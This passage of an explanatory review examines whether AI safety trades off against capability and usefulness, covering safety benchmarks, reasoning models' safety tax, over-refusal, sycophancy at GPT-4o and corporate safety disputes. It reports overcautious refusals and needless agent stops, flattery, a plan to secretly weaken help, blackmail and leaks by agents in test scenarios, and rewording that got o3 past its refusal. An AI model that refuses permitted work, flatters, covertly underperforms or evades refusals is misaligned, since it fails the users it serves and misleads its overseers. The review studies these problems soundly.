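| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
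| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The design of WMDP almost guarantees the last result, because it is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. The sycophancy result is more informative, because the test doesn't require more capable models to flatter people more. The contrast between the ETHICS and sycophancy results suggests that a model can get better at recognizing what is right without becoming more likely to do it.

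Small choices in measurement can determine whether a safety test tracks capability. For example, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and gets 90% right. But on a yes-or-no test, the first would have a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. Lower is better on this common measure, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration when they used the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they used a measure that isolates calibration.

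### What a high correlation leaves open

Safety research on a problem can be worthwhile even when the correlation is high. Suppose a hospital's chatbot repeats medical myths, and a researcher finds a way to stop it without changing anything else. Patients benefit now, even if a larger model would have fixed the problem two years later. Ren and colleagues compared different models, so their results don't measure what a safety method does to a single model. They accept, for instance, that the Brier score can be a good way to compare calibration methods on one model.

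Successful safety research can cause a high correlation between safety scores and capability. If every leading company adopts the same defense against jailbreaks, the most capable models will also be the hardest to jailbreak. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of work by Ren and colleagues, calls it ideal to find training methods that tie safety to capability in this way. A low correlation doesn't make a safety test good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

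A commenter on that summary pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much scores differ. If the worst model scores 70 on a bias test and the best scores 71, the correlation with capability could be perfect, but no company could advertise a one-point difference as a breakthrough. Ren and colleagues also examined how steeply scores rose, but their main results are correlations.

Ren and colleagues advised researchers to concentrate on problems that scaling alone won't solve. This is sensible if researchers can tell which problems those are, but the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can change. TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might also become more closely tied to it as models improve. Waiting for capability to solve a problem also means accepting the harm in the meantime and any new dangers from the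 more capable model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point that GPT-5 might deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

### Later tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them safety tests. Their results support part of Ren and colleagues' case. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used bias test, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, so a company could appear to reduce bias just by improving reasoning. Desai and colleagues also found that tests of different capabilities often ranked models similarly, which supports summarizing capability in one score.

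Safety is harder than capability to reduce to one score. Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked models differently. Whether safety rises with capability therefore depends on the test, and two researchers who use different refusal tests may get different answers.

Results from tests of AI agents are similarly mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared about 20 models' general knowledge with how they behaved. More knowledgeable models did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44) and hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, although chance could explain both changes.

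Their study also shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who had developed them. This suggests that developers' choices matter as well as capability, though other differences between the companies could be responsible. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, provides more direct evidence that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvements in capability would predict.

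The problem seems to persist in newer models. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites early evidence from several tests that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

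These studies make it unlikely that safety and capability are the same thing. They provide less evidence about whether safety research speeds up AI progress, because they compare finished models, not the effects of particular research projects.

### Interpretability and automated research

Interpretability research may help detect deception in a model, but it could also help developers build more capable models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that it could make models run faster and help developers choose better training data. For instance, if researchers can trace a model's algebra mistakes to particular training examples, developers can replace those examples.

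*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes in using models' internal signals to improve reinforcement learning, including one that used a model's attention (how it weighs different parts of a text) to decide which steps to reward. These successes suggest that safety research can have the side effect of making AI more capable, but they don't show how large that effect is.

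The benefit of interpretability to safety is also uncertain. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think interpretability could help people monitor and control AI, but say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that ordinary testing misses. Interpretability could therefore speed up AI development before it makes AI much safer, though the reverse is also possible.

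A company can't leave thousands of AI agents to run experiments if they fake results or sabotage one another's work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that alignment problems may therefore hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. Solving those problems would let companies automate both safety research and capabilities research. Whether that made people safer would depend on how companies divided the work between the two. Ren and colleagues worry that safety might get only a small share of the computing power, and that researchers could waste that share on goals that amount to making AI smarter.

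### Judging safety work by its relative gain

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging safety research by how much it improves safety relative to capability. Researchers would measure a new method's effect on a safety score and on tests of general capability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. They would prefer methods that improve safety while leaving capability almost unchanged. As an example, Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can make image classifiers better at detecting unusual inputs without making them much more accurate.

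Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems can be studied without them, and that everyone else is already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for those advances and use them. Christiano's experience with debate gives this reply some support.

The rule is hard to apply as a ratio. Suppose method X adds 1 point to a safety score and nothing to capability, while method Y adds 30 points to safety and 1 to capability. X's ratio of safety to capability is infinite, but most people would rather have Y. Comparing less extreme cases requires deciding how much danger a point of capability adds, which safety researchers and other developers already disagree about.

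Researchers also have to judge side effects that no test will show for years. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling models' internal states, includes a questionnaire in which its authors assessed their own work. They answered that it mainly improved transparency and control, and acknowledged that it might also make people less worried about deceptive AI and so encourage developers to race harder. They were candid, but they had an interest in judging their work favorably, and no one could quantify the effect.

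The rule also penalizes the methods companies have the most reason to adopt. RLHF would have scored badly in 2022 because it made GPT-3 much more useful, but that usefulness is why companies across the industry adopted it. A method that made models safer without making them better products might score perfectly and stay unused unless customers or regulators demanded it.

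## Whether safety makes products worse for their users

Making an AI safer can make it less useful to customers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it worse at mathematics, and a safeguard meant to stop terrorists may also stop a biologist. Making a chatbot more honest can seem to make it worse even if its users are better off, because people tend to rate flattering chatbots highly.

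### What safety training costs in performance

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the alignment tax on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They further trained s1.1-32B, an open-weight model, on 1,000 harmful questions, trying two sets of example answers. The DirectRefusal answers are refusals that follow a short, fixed piece of reasoning, while the SafeChain answers follow long reasoning.

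Before this training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science. Afterwards it averaged 56.3% with SafeChain and 32.5% with DirectRefusal. Qwen-32B-instruct, the ordinary model from which developers had made s1.1-32B, scored 40.8%, so DirectRefusal erased all the model's gains from learning to reason.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models, using only GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. They also gave each model 1,000 harmful questions and counted the harmful answers.

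| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| | SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.8% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal probably did so much damage because it taught the models to answer with hardly any thought. The DeepSeek model lost only about one point when trained on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, so they resembled what the smaller one would have written anyway. But the DeepSeek model stayed nearly as harmful as before. LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer, which is bad training rather than a trade-off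 between safety and performance.

SafeChain's creators had found that training on it could even improve reasoning on some tests, which Huang and colleagues' results contradict. Neither result settles how much performance a company's model would lose from safety training. Huang and colleagues did the safety training as a separate final step, which they call a simplified version of what developers do. DeepSeek says it trained R1 for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the final stage. Years earlier, OpenAI had reduced InstructGPT's performance losses by mixing ordinary text into its training.

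The experiment also found that training a model to reason made it less safe. Qwen-32B-instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions, and s1.1-32B, the version trained to reason, did so for 60.4%. Much of the safety training was undoing damage from this capabilities work.

Later methods have tried to make the repair with less loss of reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has each model write its own training examples, building on the idea that a model loses less when the examples resemble its own writing. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, this produced safer behavior than a standard form of reinforcement learning, with about the same reasoning ability and in much less time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during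 safety training.

Researchers disagree about whether the tax can disappear. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, and reports that a slight loss remained even with methods designed to reduce it. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on a new training method, defines the tax as the drop from the model's earlier reasoning score, so the tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises. The second definition is more useful because it leaves the size of the loss to be measured. The measurements so far come mostly from small and medium-sized open-weight models, and the largest commercial models may lose more or less.

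### How researchers measure over-refusal

A shopkeeper asks a chatbot which shoplifting methods to look out for, and it refuses because the question is about theft. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives this request as an example and counts a refusal as over-refusal whenever the model could have given a safe, plausible answer. Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model many such harmless requests and counting how many it refuses. They also need to test the model on harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would have a perfect over-refusal score.

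XSTest, the first benchmark for over-refusal, had 250 handwritten requests. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 automatically generated requests, and its creators used it to test 32 models. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench* that the safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. This suggests that developers were making models safer partly by having them refuse anything that looked suspicious.

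### OpenAI's move to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a way to reduce this trade-off. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same figures. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent, which a criminal can disguise with a little rewording.

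In safe-completion training, OpenAI scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and from 0 to 1 for safety, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. This teaches the model to help as far as it safely can. For example, a full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An overview that left out the dangerous details might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5.

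Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method, and had human reviewers judge their answers to 2,000 requests. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties. On 620 requests related to dangerous biology, an automated grader rated the two about equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

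Some of the gain in helpfulness is less impressive than it sounds. In the automated grading, helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, where a model could raise its score from the lowest level by adding some safety advice to a bare refusal. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, withheld the figures for the pyrotechnic charge and suggested consulting safety standards and the manufacturer's data, so a licensed fireworks technician would have found o3 more useful.

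Partial answers can also go too far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, when tested without its usual instructions, sometimes refused a dangerous request but still gave related practical details. For example, it declined to name a drug dose but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and some of them discouraged drug use. The advice may protect someone who is going to inject anyway, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the answer was a failure.

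### Over-refusal in 2026

Current models rarely refuse the easiest harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. They refused 0.4–2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, but 15.2–45.2% of those in FalseReject, a harder test. Developers have had years to train their models on requests like XSTest's, so the low refusal rates on that test may partly reflect this training.

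Jordan's results for Claude Opus 5 also show that some refusals don't come from the model itself. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content, alongside its main models. On the hardest OR-Bench requests, a classifier blocked 17.4% and Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%, so a better-trained model would not have prevented most of these refusals.

Companies report that newer models handle both harmful and harmless requests better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. But there is still sometimes a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused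 more legitimate ones.

AI agents can be overcautious about actions as well as answers. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether agents at work would go ahead with an action or stop. They stopped needlessly in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped. The benchmark has about twice as many scenarios designed to provoke needless stops as rash actions, so these rates may not apply to ordinary office work. Employers might also accept frequent needless stops if they prevent a serious mistake, such as deleting a database.

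### Biologists and security researchers

The angriest complaints come from experts whose ordinary work resembles an attack. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of security researchers at IBM, said it refused even to read blog posts remotely connected to cybersecurity. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, according to SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

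These were not isolated cases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions set by the testing firm Vals AI. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of its more general tasks went to an older, weaker model instead. Interconnects' critical review, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. These figures can all be right, because a safeguard that hardly affects the average customer can make a product useless to a virologist.

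*Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching with the block let customers in other fields use the model sooner, but biologists had to use a weaker one.

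By August, a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. This mostly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The improvement came mainly from telling patients and students apart from biologists, which is easier than telling biologists apart from attackers.

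Weidener and colleagues, who work at a company that uses AI in biology, tested how consistently models make such judgements. They wrote 47 groups of three requests in which the task stayed the same but the target became more dangerous. In one group, the requests were for a protein that binds to a human protein, one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that binds to a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, they gave these requests to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Three models refused more than half of the harmless requests.

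The models that seldom refused were not necessarily the best. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 requests for plainly dangerous help. Weidener and colleagues therefore compared each model's refusal rates for the riskiest and the most harmless requests in the main test. Grok 4.20 did best on this measure. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the riskier requests. But even the riskiest requests in the main test had a legitimate research purpose, so a high score shows that a model distinguishes levels of risk but does not show that its refusals were right.

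Refusals also do more damage when AI runs a long series of tasks. If a model predicts a protein's structure, designs a molecule to bind to it and then plans a simulation, a refusal at the second step stops the whole project. Weidener and colleagues saw the same routine requests get useful answers from one company and flat refusals from another within a week.

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful models without adequate safeguards, so it planned to make the model less useful for that work without telling the user. After an outcry, the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An AI researcher who unknowingly got weakened help might have blamed their own idea and abandoned it, whereas after a visible refusal they would at least have known to use another model.

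### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened:

1. While training the update, OpenAI added a new reward based on whether ChatGPT users had given answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.
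2. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it.
3. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
4. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favorable results from users. It chose the users, and released the update on 24 and 25 April.
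5. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

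Thumbs-up ratings can miss the problem even if every user answers honestly. Suppose 1,000 people try an update. Most want help with an email and enjoy a compliment on their writing. Ten ask whether to quit their jobs for hopeless business ideas, and the chatbot calls each idea brilliant. Those ten will probably press thumbs-up too, because it will be months before they find out that the advice was bad.

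OpenAI's safety tests didn't catch this either. Those that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on AI. The company promised to let problems with a model's behavior block future releases even when trials with users went well.

This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers objected. It is fairly credible, since OpenAI admits that it overrode a warning and made "the wrong call". The account doesn't show that OpenAI knowingly chose flattery over safety.

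### Whether people prefer flattery, and what it does to them

The GPT-4o update was extreme, but milder sycophancy is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Forum users had judged that the writer behaved badly in every story, but the models disagreed about half the time. The Decoder reports that when one writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins, GPT-4o called the intention "commendable".

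Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read an AI response that took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified or unjustified. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

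| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People who talked to the flattering chatbot often described it as objective or honest. Cheng and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusions in the published version in *Science*, which includes three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

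The experiment with real quarrels makes the case against flattery look stronger than it is, because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the person's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who prefer praise to a scolding might not prefer it to balanced advice. The scolding may also explain some of the difference in willingness to apologize. The quarrels were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologize for. The experiment with imagined quarrels avoids part of this problem, since its critical responses followed the forum's reasoning, but its participants had no real relationship at stake. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized.

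Other evidence suggests that the preference for flattery is not very strong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users said online about sycophancy and found that it irritated many of them, for instance because compliments delayed the answer. About 1.4% of the discussion was about addiction, and some people described depending on ChatGPT's approval. People who post complaints are unlikely to be typical, but their complaints show that flattery can lose a company some goodwill.

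*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI. It found a gap between what they said they wanted from AI and what the sycophantic AI gave them, and the conversations changed how they approached friends and family. A person may sincerely want frank advice and still enjoy flattery.

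### Which conflicts better methods can remove

The performance loss from safety training looks like an engineering problem. It ranged from one point to more than twenty depending on the model and training examples, and researchers keep finding methods that reduce it. Models also needlessly refuse everyday questions much less often than they used to. Where better methods can eliminate the loss, users and safety researchers have little to disagree about.

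Biology is harder, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send exactly the same request. Better classifiers help only when the requests differ, so companies have started checking who is asking. Anthropic lets approved life scientists use its models with looser safeguards, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes giving a group of testers access to advanced cybersecurity features first. These checks will probably suit a researcher at a large drug company better than an independent one with no institution to vouch for them. Some legitimate users will have to accept a worse product to protect people who may never use it.

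Sycophancy creates a conflict between what users choose in the moment and what serves them later. Better methods can reduce this conflict too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than its predecessor. A company could also ask people a month later whether the advice had helped, and train its models on those answers instead of on an instant thumbs-up. If people regretted following flattering advice, the company would have a commercial reason to stop giving it.

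Some users would still choose flattery after learning how it had affected them. A company could respect their wishes by letting users choose between a frank chatbot and a supportive one. But that wouldn't help someone a user had quarrelled with, who might never get an apology if the user chose the supportive one.

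## What companies did when safety staff and product plans collided

Most disputes between safety staff and product teams never become public. Outsiders usually learn of one when someone resigns or is fired, or when managers announce a delay. The table lists eleven public cases from 2020 to 2026. It includes Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, as safety staff.

| Date | Case | What safety staff sought | What stood against it | Who prevailed | Main source |
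|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Gebru leaves Google | Publication of a paper on the risks of language models | Managers' objections to the paper | Managers | Former employee and company |
| 2022 | Anthropic holds back the first Claude | Time for safety research | The chance to be first on the market | Safety, until March 2023 | Company |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | Computing power that the company had promised | Other research and products | Managers | Former employee and reporters |
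| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones an open-weight model | More safety tests | A planned launch | Safety, for under four weeks | Company |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI | Protection from advertisers' influence | Advertising revenue | Managers | Former employee |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | Nothing specific in public | Unspecified pressures | Unclear | Former employee |
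| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Better containment and monitoring | The research schedule | Safety, for two weeks or more | Company |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | No internet access for agents in training | The research schedule | Safety, for some weeks | Company and reporters |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | A more honest model that respects limits | An October release | Safety | Company, through reporters |
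| October 2026 | OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers becomes public | Work with outside safety groups | Rules on sensitive information, according to OpenAI | Managers, for disputed reasons | Former employees and company |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | More time for safety and security | The training schedule | Safety, for at least six weeks | Company |

Companies are the source for every case in which safety concerns prevailed over product plans, and former employees are a main source for every case in which product plans prevailed. This pattern would appear even if the two outcomes were equally common, because companies gain from publicizing their restraint, and researchers who lost an argument have more reason to speak out than those who won.

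### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She had written a paper about large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. It covered the energy used to train the models, the prejudices they pick up from the internet, and people's habit of mistaking fluent text for understanding. Google already used such models in its search engine.

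Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that she had sent it for internal review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, replied that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information, but never for the quality of the literature review. Dean may have been right about the gaps, but authors can fix such gaps before publication, and Google had asked her to withdraw the paper. It appeared in March 2021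 anyway.

A month earlier Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. It found that companies commonly acted only after a complaint or bad publicity, and that much of the work depended on individuals who pushed for it themselves.

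Ali, Christin and colleagues looked for the reasons in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The people they interviewed struggled to get attention in companies organized around launch dates. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Suppose an employee wants two more weeks to test a photo-tagging tool on darker skin. The engineers' bonuses depend on the launch date, no company target counts the people the tool will mislabel, and the one manager who supported the test has just moved to another team. The tool launches on time without the extra testing, even though nobody decided against fairness.

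People who kept raising such problems took a personal risk. Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 for *It's About Power* (2023). They found that some felt unable to object because they needed the salary or a work visa.

These studies are small, and people with complaints may have been more eager to take part. They also describe companies before the current AI boom, when few ethics teams had the money or the access to top managers that safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic now have. The studies are more useful for explaining how safety staff lose arguments than for estimating how often this happens.

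### Superalignment's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the promise as 20% of the company's total, which would have been far more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and another 900 over the next four years, the team would get 20 units, or 2% of the total.

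Leike and Sutskever announced in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time. According to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, he also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and found it increasingly hard to do its research. OpenAI closed the team that week, less than a year after announcing it. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving its share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

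Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. In a longer reply, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record and wrote that delaying releases would be acceptable if safety required it. OpenAI also said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. This could have been sensible, since safety researchers may have more influence working alongside the people who train a model than in a separate team. But neither reply included the amount of computing power the team had received, which was the obvious way to answer the complaint.

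Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had a stake in the dispute both as a former employee and as someone working for a competitor. But Fortune's reporting drew on several sources, which makes his account more credible.

Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. OpenAI had dismissed two of them over alleged leaks, and only some of the others explained why they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who did, had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI, and said he gave up shares to be free to criticize it.

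### The resignations of February 2026

The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI after two years, in the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, and she worried that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to exploit this. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its rules but feared that later ones would not. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations.

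Hitzig resigned after losing an argument about how OpenAI should make money. She predicted that the company would break its promises but did not accuse it of having already done so, so outsiders can check later whether she was right.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the same week. In his resignation letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, including at Anthropic, how hard it is for people to act on their values, and that he planned to study poetry. He didn't name any decision he opposed, so the letter is very weak evidence that Anthropic overrules its safety staff.

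OpenAI also dismantled its mission alignment team that week, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The team was meant to help ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization, and it may have been, but Ali and colleagues' interviewees had described routine reorganizations as one of the obstacles they faced.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

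Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. On 8 October 2026, about a week after the company dismissed them, they published an open letter to its board members and safety committees. Each has described what happened, in posts and statements reported by Financial Express, the Associated Press (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

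| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email inbox | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the non-profit investigating the attack on Hugging Face | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and nobody told him what he had done wrong. |
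| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and leaked nothing. |

OpenAI has not confirmed these reasons. It replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

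Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak, who had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, believes those warnings were the reason. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three denied leaking to The Information, which had written about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor.

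Both claims remain unproved. OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three mishandled information. Korbak and Balesni have described their suspicions about the company's motive but have produced no document or witness to support them. Another possibility is that the rules were unclear. The three wrote that OpenAI was developing some of its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, a researcher could have acted in good faith and still done something that managers considered a serious violation.

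Whatever the motive, the dismissals may discourage other staff. Someone at OpenAI who wants to ask METR about a worrying test result now has to wonder whether they could be fired for it. OpenAI tried to reassure people by saying it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. It also agreed with the three that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models.

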